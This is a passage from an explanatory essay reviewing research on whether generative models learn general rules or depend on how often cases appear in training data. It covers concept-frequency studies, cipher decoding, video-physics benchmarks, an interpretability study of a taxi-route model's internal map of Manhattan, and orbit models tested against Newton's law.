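In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how a model's performance on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in training data. They took 4,029 concepts, such as animal species, household objects and activities, from 27 standard tests. For each concept, they searched five public training collections, the largest with about 400 million pictures, and counted the pictures whose caption mentioned the concept and in which an image-tagging program also detected it. They then compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, 10 that match pictures to text and 24 that generate pictures.

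Performance rose linearly as frequency rose exponentially. If, for illustration, every tenfold increase in examples added 10 percentage points of accuracy, then gaining 10 points would take 900 more pictures starting from 100, but 900,000 more starting from 100,000.

Models might do well on common concepts only because their training data contained near-copies of the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million, and examined models trained on the rest. How often a concept appeared in the training data still predicted how well the models did on it, and the same was true in an experiment with entirely synthetic pictures and captions.

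These results support the excuse more than the accusation. Most of the concepts are names, and no rule connects the word "tench" with how that fish looks. Even a learner with a perfect understanding of animals would have to see a labelled tench. But it might need only a few, and the large number of examples these models need suggests that they learn names much less efficiently than people do. Part of the slope could also arise because some of the tests ask for species of birds or types of aircraft, and rare kinds may be harder to tell apart as well as less common.

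The models are now old, and the image generators include early versions of Stable Diffusion and DALL-E Mini. Udandarao and colleagues also built *Let It Wag!*, a test of rare concepts. Models trained on larger datasets, including some that are not public, did significantly worse on it than on ordinary tests.

Ciphers give a better test of the accusation because the same rule applies to every message. In a shift cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, and the reader shifts it back. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 decoded such a cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was unlikely.

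The drop fits the accusation, since someone who shifts the letters reliably has no need to guess which words are probable. But GPT-4 must have had some command of the letter shifts to reach even 13%, because nobody decodes a whole sequence of unlikely words by luck. It probably combined an unreliable decoding with its expectations about text, much as people do when they read bad handwriting. McCoy and colleagues write that their perspective makes language models more impressive in some ways, because it is remarkable that a system built to predict the next word can decode ciphers at all.

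In 2024 the same group tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better, especially on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate when the answer was likely text, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases. Letting the model work through intermediate steps therefore reduced the frequency effect, which suggests that a missing rule did not cause all of the effect.

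### Simulated collisions

Video generators allow a similar test with physical laws, which apply equally to common and rare events. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) made the training videos with a simulator, so they knew both the laws and every example in them. They trained the generating part of each model from scratch, and only the component that compresses the videos had been trained on real footage.

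In the simplest experiments, a ball rolled at constant speed, two balls collided, or a ball fell along a curved path. Kang and colleagues gave each model the first three frames, had it generate the rest, and compared the balls' speeds in the generated frames with the correct speeds. They then tested the models on three kinds of cases.

In familiar cases, the sizes and speeds were new but within the range of the training videos. For a ball rolling at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average error of 0.012. This is close to perfect, since the same measuring method gave an error of 0.010 on the simulator's own videos.

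The same model's error rose to 0.427 on out-of-distribution cases, where sizes or speeds were outside the training range. More training data did not reliably lower the error. A smaller model had an error of 0.433 when trained on 30,000 videos, 0.328 on 300,000 and 0.358 on 3 million.

Recombined cases put known objects together in new ways. The videos drew on eight types of object, including balls, bars and jars, and each used four, which allows 70 combinations. Kang and colleagues kept 10 combinations for testing and had people judge whether the generated videos looked physically possible. The share judged implausible was 67% after the model trained on 6 combinations, 18% after 30, and 10% after 60.

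Defenders can point out that more varied data fixed most of the failures on recombined cases. Critics can reply that every pair of object types already interacted in the 6 combinations. A learner that had learned how the objects collide should have needed only those, but the model's implausible outputs fell to 10% only after training on ten times as many combinations and ten times as many videos.

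The errors suggest how the models worked. Kang and colleagues trained one model only on fast balls, some rolling left and some right, then gave it a slow ball rolling right. Sometimes the ball turned round and rolled left. They think the model was imitating the nearest training example, a ball going the other way. Another model, trained only on red balls and blue squares, turned a red square into a ball. This kind of substitution happened in all 1,400 tests, which indicates that the models matched by colour before shape.

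The models did more than copy their training videos, however. When the videos left out a small range of speeds, the models usually filled the gap correctly, and they predicted collisions at unseen speeds well if the training data surrounded those speeds. They failed mainly at speeds outside the training range.

Kang and colleagues write that a person who has learned a physical law can easily apply it to situations never observed before. They also note that scientists took centuries to formulate Newton's laws. Both statements are true, and they show why it is difficult to compare the models with people. A person who predicts how a slow ball will roll has watched slow and fast things move for years, but the models were trained only on videos of a few coloured shapes. Videos of fast balls don't rule out a world in which slow balls behave differently, and videos of red balls and blue squares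 don't rule out a law that red things are round.

To extrapolate correctly, a learner has to prefer the simpler law among those that fit the data, but these models followed the nearest example instead. This is good evidence that they had not grasped the laws of motion, and it shows that this way of training does not guarantee a preference for simple laws. It is weaker evidence about models trained on millions of hours of real footage, which contain slow balls, red squares and much else.

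Researchers have since looked for the same behaviour in larger models. *PhysWeep* (2026) tests the nearest-example hypothesis on open video generators, but this is hard to do outside a simulator. Of 110 clips generated with LTX-Video to show pendulums outside the usual range, only one passed the paper's filter. *PhysWeep* also mentions earlier work that traces such imitation partly to classifier-free guidance, a setting that makes the output follow the prompt more strongly and can exaggerate the most common patterns. A model might therefore produce the usual scene because of this setting, even if it had learned that others were possible.

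Other work also suggests that a model's output doesn't fully show what it has learned. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that the internal states of video generators contain a readable signal of whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the generated video breaks the relevant physical law. As with letter counts, researchers may be able to read a signal that the model doesn't use. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) looks for the cause in attention, the mechanism through which parts of the video and the prompt exchange information. Its example of a bouncing basketball comes from a small model with 1.3 billion parameters. If faulty attention causes many physics errors, neither a shortage of training data nor a missing rule fully explains them.

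### Filmed experiments

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested commercial and research models on real events. Their Physics-IQ benchmark contains 66 scenes, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle or a burning match lowered into water. They filmed each scene twice from each of three angles. A model receives the start of a video and generates the next five seconds. The score depends on whether movement occurs in the right places, at the right times and in the right amount, and on how closely the pixels match those of the real video. A second real recording of the same scene would score 100.

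The best of eight models, a version of Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored 10.0, although its videos were the most realistic. When another AI model was shown pairs of real and generated videos, it picked out Sora's fakes 55.6% of the time, little better than chance. Motamed and colleagues conclude that visual realism does not imply physical understanding.

Sora's low score is weak evidence for this. Sora often cut to a new camera angle, which the scoring penalises heavily, and Motamed and colleagues expected its score to rise substantially if a later version kept the camera still. A better example is a Runway Gen 3 video in which every frame looked good, but a lit candle appeared from nowhere when the match touched the water.

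Physics-IQ is also weaker evidence about rare scenes than its domino row suggests. Motamed and colleagues chose unusual scenes so that models could not reproduce remembered videos, but they did not count how often similar scenes occur in training data or compare each one with a common counterpart. The clearest sign of a frequency effect is an anecdote from their early trials, in which Google's Lumiere was given a red pool table and immediately turned it green, the colour of most pool tables.

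*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, found serious faults in the test. It judged 69 of 198 prompts unclear. Some left out information needed to predict the outcome, and a few were wrong about what happened. In 59 videos, the scoring picked up movement unrelated to the experiment, such as a platform turning. Two of the original researchers advised on the audit.

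Better prompts made a large difference to some models. On the original scoring, they raised Sora 2 from 12.7 to 25.3, mostly by stopping unwanted camera movement. The physical laws were the same in both versions, so the original wording had roughly halved Sora 2's score. On the corrected test, six newer generators still scored only about 25 to 35 out of 100. Those scores use a different formula, so they can't be compared with VideoPoet's earlier 29.5 to measure progress.

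Rädsch and colleagues also found that Sora 2 had changed. With the original prompts, it scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025, soon after its release, but averaged 12.7 in April 2026. The product name stayed the same, and users could not find out what OpenAI had altered. This 30-point fall is much larger than most of the differences between models from which people draw conclusions about understanding.

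### Driving a nail with a book

A direct test of the accusation needs pairs of events that follow the same physical principle but differ in how common they are. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a test from everyday tools in *TAILOR*. The benchmark, also known as Tailor-Bench, has 80 tasks, each with five tools. One is the usual tool, such as a hammer for driving a nail. Two are unconventional but would work, such as a heavy book. The other two can't do the job, such as a sponge for cutting a carrot, so the correct picture or video shows the attempt failing.

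Li and colleagues wrote two kinds of prompt for each tool. A predictive prompt leaves the model to work out what will happen, while a descriptive prompt states the outcome for the model to show. They tested four image generators and four video generators, including Nano-Banana-2, Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. People scored the results on several checklists. One checklist, interaction accuracy, covers whether the tool acts on the object correctly and whether the right change follows.

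With predictive prompts, the eight models' interaction accuracy, averaged from the human scores, was 65% for regular tools, 43% for unconventional ones and 38% for impossible ones. Every model did worse with unconventional tools than with regular ones, with Veo 3.1 dropping from 80% to 47%. Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on memorised interaction templates and do not reason about properties such as rigidity and sharpness.

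The drop from regular to unconventional tools fits the accusation, since a rigid, heavy object drives a nail whether or not it is a hammer. But Li and colleagues assumed, without counting, that unconventional tools are rare in the training data. This is probably right for books and nails, but without counts nobody can calculate how steeply scores fall as tools become rarer. The models also lost about a third of the marks with regular tools, so they did not have a firm grasp of the common cases either. And the unconventional tools may be harder for reasons other than rarity. The researchers had GPT-5 propose objects that might work but would be less suitable than the usual tool, and people then checked its suggestions. Even someone who understands nails well might be unsure how far a book would drive one.

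In Li and colleagues' results, unconventional tools gave the models nearly as much extra trouble with setting up the scene as with the interaction. Instruction adherence, a checklist of whether the right objects are present with the right properties and in a sensible arrangement, was 21 points lower on average for unconventional tools than for regular ones, and interaction accuracy was 23 points lower. They write that the largest drops were in the scores for interaction and physical realism, which would point to a failure of physical reasoning, but the similar drop in instruction adherence raises a further doubt about that explanation.

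Descriptive prompts, which told the models what a book would do to a nail, for example, raised average interaction accuracy with unconventional tools only from 43% to 44%. The gain should have been much larger if the models failed because they could not work out the outcome, so most of the failures don't depend on predicting it. The models may be unable to show a rare event even when they know how it ends, perhaps because they tend to draw a hammer with a nail. Li and colleagues also suggest this explanation. The half-full wine glass is a similar case, since the prompt stated exactly how much wine to draw.

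These results make the accusation only a little more probable. A model that grasped the mechanics of tools should do better than 43%, but it could still draw unfamiliar scenes badly. The test would be more informative if the common and rare scenes were equally demanding and the model also answered separate questions about the outcome in words.

Frequency can't be the only influence either. *Apple-π* (2026) found that video models did worse on real-world scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws. Models that learn from internet video have presumably seen far more real scenes than simulated ones, so frequency alone would predict the opposite. *Apple-π* attributes the gap to the difficulty of tracking objects in realistic footage. It also found that models did worse when an event involved several laws in succession, with each starting from the result of the one before.

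### What outsiders cannot check

The most useful evidence for the excuse would be a model that handles rare cases after training on only a few examples. *PhysRVG* (2026) reports a similar result. Its video model received extra training on simple pendulums, such as a clock's pendulum or a single swinging ball, and then produced plausible motion for other pendulums. But the evidence is a selection of videos. The model had also presumably learned from a large body of footage before this training, and if that footage included other pendulums, the extra training may only have brought out an ability the model already had.

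The same uncertainty affects most of the commercial systems. OpenAI's staff could find out whether someone added pictures of brimming wine glasses to the training data in early 2025, but outsiders can't. If the model was trained on few such pictures, it succeeded by transferring what it had learned from other pictures, and the earlier half-full glasses reflected a weakness that a better model could overcome without added examples. If it was trained on thousands, its success shows only that more examples of a case improve performance on that case, which both sides accept.

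Udandarao and colleagues found that the frequencies of concepts were strongly correlated across the training collections they studied, although these differed in how they were gathered and filtered. A researcher can therefore use a public collection to estimate which scenes are likely to be rare in a secret one. But this estimate misses anything that a company adds on purpose, which was also the worry about the published prompts in the image bet. Companies are less likely to have added pictures of obscure rare scenes, so these are better test cases than clocks and wine glasses.

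Another way around the problem is to invent cases that training data is unlikely to contain, as the ARC puzzles also aim to do. *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) tests models that read both pictures and text on simulated collisions that break real laws, such as the conservation of momentum, by asking what will happen to the objects. The models struggled. Success would have been strong evidence that a model could work out a new rule, because remembering footage of real collisions doesn't help here. Failure is harder to interpret, because expecting momentum to be conserved, which helps a model answer ordinary questions correctly, will lead it to answer these incorrectly.

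## Taxi routes that seemed to show a broken map of Manhattan

Researchers can avoid the problem of secret training data by training a model themselves on a small world whose rules they know completely. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with taxi rides in Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They represented the borough as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and turned each ride into a string of tokens giving the origin, the destination, a series of directions such as N, NE or W, and a marker for the end of the ride. They trained the models only to predict the next token and never gave them a map.

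Vafa and colleagues trained three models, each on a different kind of route. The first learned from 2.9 million shortest routes between places where real taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers in 2014. The second learned from 31 million routes that would be the shortest if traffic slowed some streets at random. The third learned from 91 million random walks through the streets, each ending after a random number of turns. All three had the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The first model had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

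At almost every step, the turn the models rated most probable was legal, meaning that a street leads that way from the current intersection. For new pairs of origin and destination, the shortest-path model gave the true shortest route 97% of the time. Vafa and colleagues still concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

### Why legal turns are not enough

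Their claim rests on an exact definition. They treat Manhattan as a deterministic finite automaton, a system with a finite number of states in which the current state and the next move always fix the next state. Here a state is the taxi's current intersection together with its destination. A model recovers the world if, for every state q and every sequence of moves s that leads to q,

sequences the model can produce after s = sequences that are legal from q

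The model must allow every legal route and no illegal one, regardless of how the taxi reached its current position. Since language models give every token at least a tiny probability, Vafa and colleagues count a turn as allowed only if its probability is above 1%. The definition covers only which sequences a model accepts, not how it works internally, and this became important two years later.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the world if, after every sequence, it allows exactly the legal next moves. They also show that a model can have 99% accuracy on next moves without recovering anything about the world. Their example is a simplified game of Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. On a board with 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the board and gives each column a probability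 of 1/7 makes a legal next move in more than 99% of states.

The model can do this because most boards allow the same next move. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, guarantees that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. But the shortest such sequence may be long. Two half-empty boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so a test that checks only the next move cannot show whether a model distinguishes them.

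Vafa and colleagues therefore designed two tests that look further ahead. The compression test takes two partial routes of equal length that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. It samples 30 complete continuations of the first route from the model. The pair fails if the model rejects any turn in these continuations when they follow the second route. The distinction test takes two different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal from only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model allows from that state but not from the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct.

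The random-walk model scored 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall, but it passed the compression test for only half of the states. The shortest-path model scored 0.10 on compression and 0.20 on distinction recall. Models can pass these tests, as one trained on synthetic games of Othello scored at least 0.98 on all three measures. Another Othello model, trained on championship games, scored 0.00 on compression.

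A model can score only 0.50 on compression even if it is rarely inconsistent. Suppose each continuation has 70 turns, so the model must be consistent on 2,100 turns to pass, and inconsistencies are independent. It would then fail half the time if it were inconsistent on only about one turn in 3,000. The score also depends on the 1% threshold. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it to 0.01%, the random-walk model scored 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on recall. Lowering it further, to 0.0001%, raised compression to 0.99 but cut recall to 0.11, because the model then allowed many illegal turns. No threshold gave a perfect result, so the model never met the definition, but it came fairly close at some thresholds.

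### The map drawn from the routes

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. They gave each model 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination and fed the routes it produced to a reconstruction program. The program starts with the real intersections and adds real streets as long as they fit the route. When the model makes a turn that no real street permits, the program adds a made-up street up to half a mile long, ending where it can fit the most of the turns that follow. The random-walk model's map was a tangle, with some streets labelled northwest heading east and others that would have needed flyovers.

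The researchers argued that a few random mistakes could not have caused the tangled map. They took correct rides, inserted a wrong direction into as many of them as the model had got wrong, and ran the program again. The new map was much closer to the real one.

This control rules out scattered copying errors, but a model with a good map could also lose track of the taxi's position. A single mislabelled turn should add only a short false street to the next intersection, because the rest of the ride still fits the true route. If the model instead makes its turns as though the taxi were several blocks away, the following turns fit the streets there, and the program should have to draw a long false street to reach them.

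Detours seemed to confirm that the model's map was broken. At each step, with a fixed probability, Vafa and colleagues replaced the model's turn with the legal turn it rated least probable, always leaving a possible route to the destination. When they replaced 1% of turns, the shortest-path model validly completed 66% of rides, down from 99%. This model's training rides average about 38 turns, and a ride of that length has a 0.99³⁸, or 68%, chance of containing no replacement. The drop is about what we would expect if a single detour nearly always ruined the ride.

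The random-walk model was much more robust, completing 93% of rides when half of its turns were replaced and 51% when three quarters were. Press coverage left out this difference. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa says that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%, which matches the shortest-path model but not the random-walk model. The article describes the models in general as lacking an accurate internal map.

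The summary of *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, extends the finding to the best large language models. The taxi models are poor evidence for this because they had learned only routes. The original paper did test language models of the time, but on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the arrangement. Its compression score was only 0.21, because when two sets of statements left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible.

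### Looking inside the model

A model could produce a bad route because its map is bad, or because it misplaces the taxi on a good map. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the internal activity of the random-walk model to try to distinguish between these explanations.

They used probes, as in the work on letter counting, and causal interventions. In a causal intervention, researchers change a network's internal activity and check whether the output changes as it should if the network uses the information encoded there. Vafa and colleagues had already used a probe on the random-walk model, and it identified the taxi's current intersection with 99% accuracy. They regarded this kind of test as incomplete, and encoding a taxi's location does not amount to having a map.

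The model has 48 layers, and at each layer its state is a list of 1,600 numbers. Beckmann and colleagues averaged these lists over many rides through the same intersection and subtracted the overall average. This gave them a direction in the 1,600-dimensional space that represents that intersection. To find the taxi in a new ride, they looked for the intersection whose average was closest to the model's state. At layer 18, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

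They then tried to change the taxi's location in the model's state without changing the input. They chose two intersections that were each one turn away from the same destination but required different turns to reach it. With the taxi at the first, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the model's state and added the direction of the second. If the model uses these directions to navigate, it should now choose the turn that is right at the second intersection. It did so in 93% of 200 such scenes, compared with 8% when they used the directions of random intersections and never when they left the state alone. Of the intersections they could test across the whole map, 94% were ones where the edit worked in more than half of the scenes.

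A map also needs streets, so Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the model encodes which turns are legal at each intersection and where they lead. For 99.4% of the intersections, they could read the exact set of legal turns from the intersection's direction. They then inserted an intersection's direction, fed the model a turn, and measured which other intersections became more active. Out of 4,516 candidates, the correct next intersection had the largest increase in activity for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. They also trained probes to predict the next intersection from the model's state in ordinary rides. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training, compared with 0.03% when the researchers shuffled the answers.

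Even on the better of these street tests, about one answer in ten is wrong, so the paper's description of the map as "highly faithful" is fair for intersections and somewhat generous for streets. A low score can also come from the test itself. In a smaller model whose training Beckmann and colleagues followed, the top-five score on the insertion test fell from 59% to 32% over the later part of training, while the probes' accuracy rose from 72% to 83%. They think the insertion test is too unlike a normal ride, because it supplies only one earlier position. They therefore treat a good score on it as evidence that the model encodes streets, and a bad score as inconclusive. Defenders of language models likewise treat failures on behavioural tests as inconclusive.

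To use its map, the model also has to keep track of the taxi. It does this mainly from its own record of recent positions, not by adding up all the turns since the start. When the researchers erased that record on rides of 27 to 34 moves, their accuracy at reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%.

The model also has to head for the destination. Beckmann and colleagues found a part of the model's state that indicates the direction of the goal, which they named the goal compass. The direction they read from it had a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they set the compass to a direction of their choice, the taxi went roughly that way. When they removed it, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the share of rides that reached the most distant destinations fell from 94% to 23%.

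### How the model gets lost

The model represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a 1,600-dimensional space, and 244 dimensions hold 90% of the variation among them. The directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so they overlap, which is called superposition. The angle between an intersection's direction and the closest other direction averages 48 degrees. The cosine of this angle is about 0.67, so a signal of strength 100 for the true intersection also produces a reading of about 67 for the intersection with the closest direction.

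The gap between the two readings is what keeps the taxi in the right place:

gap ≈ signal strength × (1 − 0.67)

At a strength of 360 the gap is about 120, and at 171 it is only 56. Random activity elsewhere in the network adds noise to both readings. The true intersection usually stays ahead when the signal is strong, but when it is weak, noise can lift another intersection's reading above the true one's or let the wrong intersection influence the choice of turn. The model may then make a turn that would be legal at the wrong intersection but is impossible at the taxi's location.

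Most of these mix-ups do no harm. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is usually legal at the true one. The record of recent positions can then correct the error at the next step. In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues reported that sequence models tend to group states with the same legal next moves, and took this as a sign that the models had not learned the full state of the world. The taxi model groups intersections this way too, but it also distinguishes between individual ones.

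The tangled map came from rides that put the model in situations it had rarely seen in training. Beckmann and colleagues call these rides the stress test. The median distance from origin to destination was 32 moves, compared with 9 in the training rides. The model still reached the destination for 81% of origin-destination pairs, and it made an illegal turn on 8.5% of rides. The position signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states make up only 0.1% of states in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the stress test, but 57% of the test's illegal turns occurred in them.

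Beckmann and colleagues checked this explanation by changing the signal and the noise. Weakening the signal and adding noise in rides without errors produced illegal turns. Removing the noise lowered the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90% in the four types of failure that account for 93.5% of the illegal turns. This is good evidence that noise in the position signal causes most of the illegal turns, since removing it would not have helped if the model had stored the streets wrongly.

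The detour test has a similar problem. When the researchers forced the least probable legal turn three quarters of the time, the model made an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides and stopped in the wrong place on another 10.7%. No single forced turn disrupted the position signal, but together the turns took the taxi away from its goal along routes unlike those in the training data, and the signal faded.

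The compression test result is the most damaging to the original interpretation. The test is meant to detect when a model fails to treat two routes to the same intersection as equivalent. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and 94 failed. In every pair, the model's state correctly indicated the shared intersection at the end of both routes. The disagreements arose later, during the long continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination, the score fell from 0.98 for destinations up to 4 moves away to 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away. The test therefore largely measured how long the model could track its position.

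Finally, the researchers strengthened the correct position signal after every move. The share of stress-test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, successful detour rides from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This removed about two thirds of the stress-test failures, but only a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the compression failures. A strong signal at one layer may not be enough to overcome the noise, or the remaining failures may have other causes. The experiment shows that the rest of the model can use a good position signal. Because the researchers worked out the taxi's true position themselves, it remains unclear whether the model could produce such a signal unaided on these rides.

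### How much of the first verdict survives

The random-walk model still has not recovered Manhattan by the 2024 definition, because it accepts some impossible routes and treats some equivalent routes differently. Nothing found inside it changes that. But Vafa and colleagues also wrote that the model's underlying world model was incoherent, and MIT's article said that the models had formed no accurate internal map. The new evidence contradicts both statements for this model, which has an internal representation of the intersections and most of the streets and uses it to choose turns. The evidence does not settle whether a map that the model cannot use reliably amounts to understanding.

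The two models trained on shortest routes are different. The table shows their scores on Vafa and colleagues' tests alongside what Beckmann and colleagues found inside them. The detour column gives the share of rides completed when three quarters of the model's turns were each replaced with the least probable legal turn.

| Training rides | Compression | Distinction recall | Detour rides completed | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersection predicted by probe |
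|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 51% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The original verdict looks right for the first two models, although the 12.7% probably understates what the shortest-path model contains. In a separate comparison on that model, a trained probe identified the current intersection 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averaging method, but edits based on the probe changed the next turn as intended in only 20.5% of cases. The model's state contains the taxi's location, but there is little sign that the model uses it as a position on a map. Both models do have a working goal compass, only slightly less accurate than the random-walk model's. The shortest-path model was the best at finding short routes even though its map was poor.

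In this small sample, the model with the good internal map did far better on every behavioural test than the two without one. But it was a mistake to treat every score below 1 as a sign of an incoherent map.

The two tests can be compared by their likelihood ratios, meaning how much more probable a failure is in a model without a good map than in a model with one. The shortest-path model can serve as an example of the first kind and the random-walk model as an example of the second. A failed compression trial has a probability of about 0.9 in the shortest-path model and 0.5 in the random-walk model, a ratio of only 1.8. On the distinction test, the shortest-path model misses 80% of the true differences and the random-walk model fewer than 1%, so the ratio is at least 80. These ratios come from two models and may not hold for others. But they suggest that people who wanted to know about the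 map should have given more weight to the distinction test, which the random-walk model passed, than to the drawing of tangled streets.

The 2026 paper comes closest to a replication by running its tests on two smaller models that another group had trained on random walks. In both, Beckmann and colleagues could read more than 99% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and their probes for the next intersection were right 82% of the time in one model and 95% in the other. The smaller models also made fewer illegal turns than the large one and confused intersections less often, perhaps because they had trained for longer. All of this work comes from one team and uses one city, with a fixed set of states and no uncertainty about where a turn leads. It shows that a model with a good map can still produce bad routes, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens in systems such as ChatGPT.

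### Orbits without Newton's law

A year after the taxi paper, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried a different test. They taught a model a new task with a few examples and looked at how it generalised, rather than checking its outputs on its original task. A learner that has grasped how a domain works should generalise in line with its rules. They call the test an inductive bias probe, since a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others.

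Vafa and colleagues take their main example from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions very accurately from the shapes of their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained those shapes by a force. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, with the planets' positions written as tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They wanted to know whether the model had learned only the shapes of the orbits, like Kepler, or also the force that explains them, like Newton.

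In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's state consists of its position and velocity relative to the sun and the two masses. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples of some simple quantity calculated from this state, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. They then compared the copies' predictions for new orbits. If the model generalised from the Newtonian state, it should have given similar answers for similar states and different answers for different ones, but it often did the reverse.

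They also trained the model to predict the gravitational force itself. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues gave the model the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. After training it on thousands of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on its predictions. On five samples the program returned five different formulas, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and never Newton's law. A simple method that received the true states and predicted by finding the most similar known cases led to the correct law all five times.

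Vafa and colleagues write that the model behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weak evidence for this, because all five samples came from the predictions of the same unchanged model. A more likely explanation for the differences is that no simple law fits the model's predictions well. The model still fails to generalise as Newton's law would, but the formulas do not show that it contains five laws.

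The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its orbit around a much heavier sun hardly does, so even a perfect physicist could not work out the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the model two true force values from each test orbit. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies closer in mass, whose motion reveals more about their masses, but it failed too.

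The test is harder to apply to commercial language models, which outsiders usually cannot retrain in this way. In a small experiment, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received 450 positions of a planet, with the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, and each model had to write out all 450 values. Their training text contains plenty of physics, so the models may have learned the law of gravity but failed to identify the quantity or carry out the calculation.

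Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the orbit model failed to learn Newtonian mechanics, but attribute the failure to design choices, including representing positions as tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token, so the model started with no information that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001. It had to learn the layout of space from the data, much as a language model has to learn how its tokens are spelled.

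Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned the layout only roughly. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from its token's internal representation explained 86% of the variation. When they plotted a circular orbit as the model represented it, the points formed four blurred clouds. A model that represents distance this inaccurately has little chance of applying a law that depends on the square of the distance.

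Using a simpler dataset of waves in one dimension, they measured how the quality of this layout depends on the number of tokens, V, and the amount of training data, D:

share of variation missed ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, if the number of intervals doubles, keeping the layout equally good takes about 2.2 times as much data. Finer intervals make each position more exact but the layout harder to learn.

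The explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the same model predicted orbits almost perfectly and must have had usable information about position in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could store the layout in a way that a linear readout misses. Their stronger evidence is that the model learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had, after they gave it coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training examples to keep small errors from building up.

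To get from Kepler to Newton, they also had to limit how far back the model could look. Newton's laws give a planet's next position, after a short time Δt, from its last two positions:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous − (GM × current / r³) × Δt²

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the sun's mass, and the last term is the effect of the sun's pull. A model that sees the whole path so far can fit an ellipse to it and continue the curve without calculating a force. A model that sees only the last few positions has too little of the curve to do this, and Liu and colleagues report that such a model developed an internal representation of the force.

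So a transformer can learn a Newtonian model of planetary motion, and the 2025 failure was not due to a limit of this kind of network. But the critics had to build in the assumption that the future depends only on the immediate past, which is a substantial hint about the form of the law. Their orbit data were also simpler, with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass. Nothing in the original data required the model to represent forces, because Vafa and colleagues had left out the planets' pull on one another, and without it every planet follows an exact ellipse. A model that represented each orbit by its ellipse would have predicted all its training data correctly, but could still have had trouble learning forces from a few examples.

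## Reordered alphabets and the Tower of Hanoi

Liu and colleagues blamed the orbit model's failure partly on how its makers had written positions as tokens. Two disputes about language models center on a similar explanation, that the test required something besides reasoning. The extra demand was counting along an unfamiliar alphabet in one dispute and writing out an answer that could run to thousands of moves in the other. Anyone can propose an extra demand after a model has failed, but the proposal is more convincing if somebody tests that demand separately and if the people who passed the test had to meet it too.

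### Analogies between strings of letters

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced puzzles that reduce analogy to strings of letters. Here is a simple one:

a b c d → a b c e

i j k l → ?

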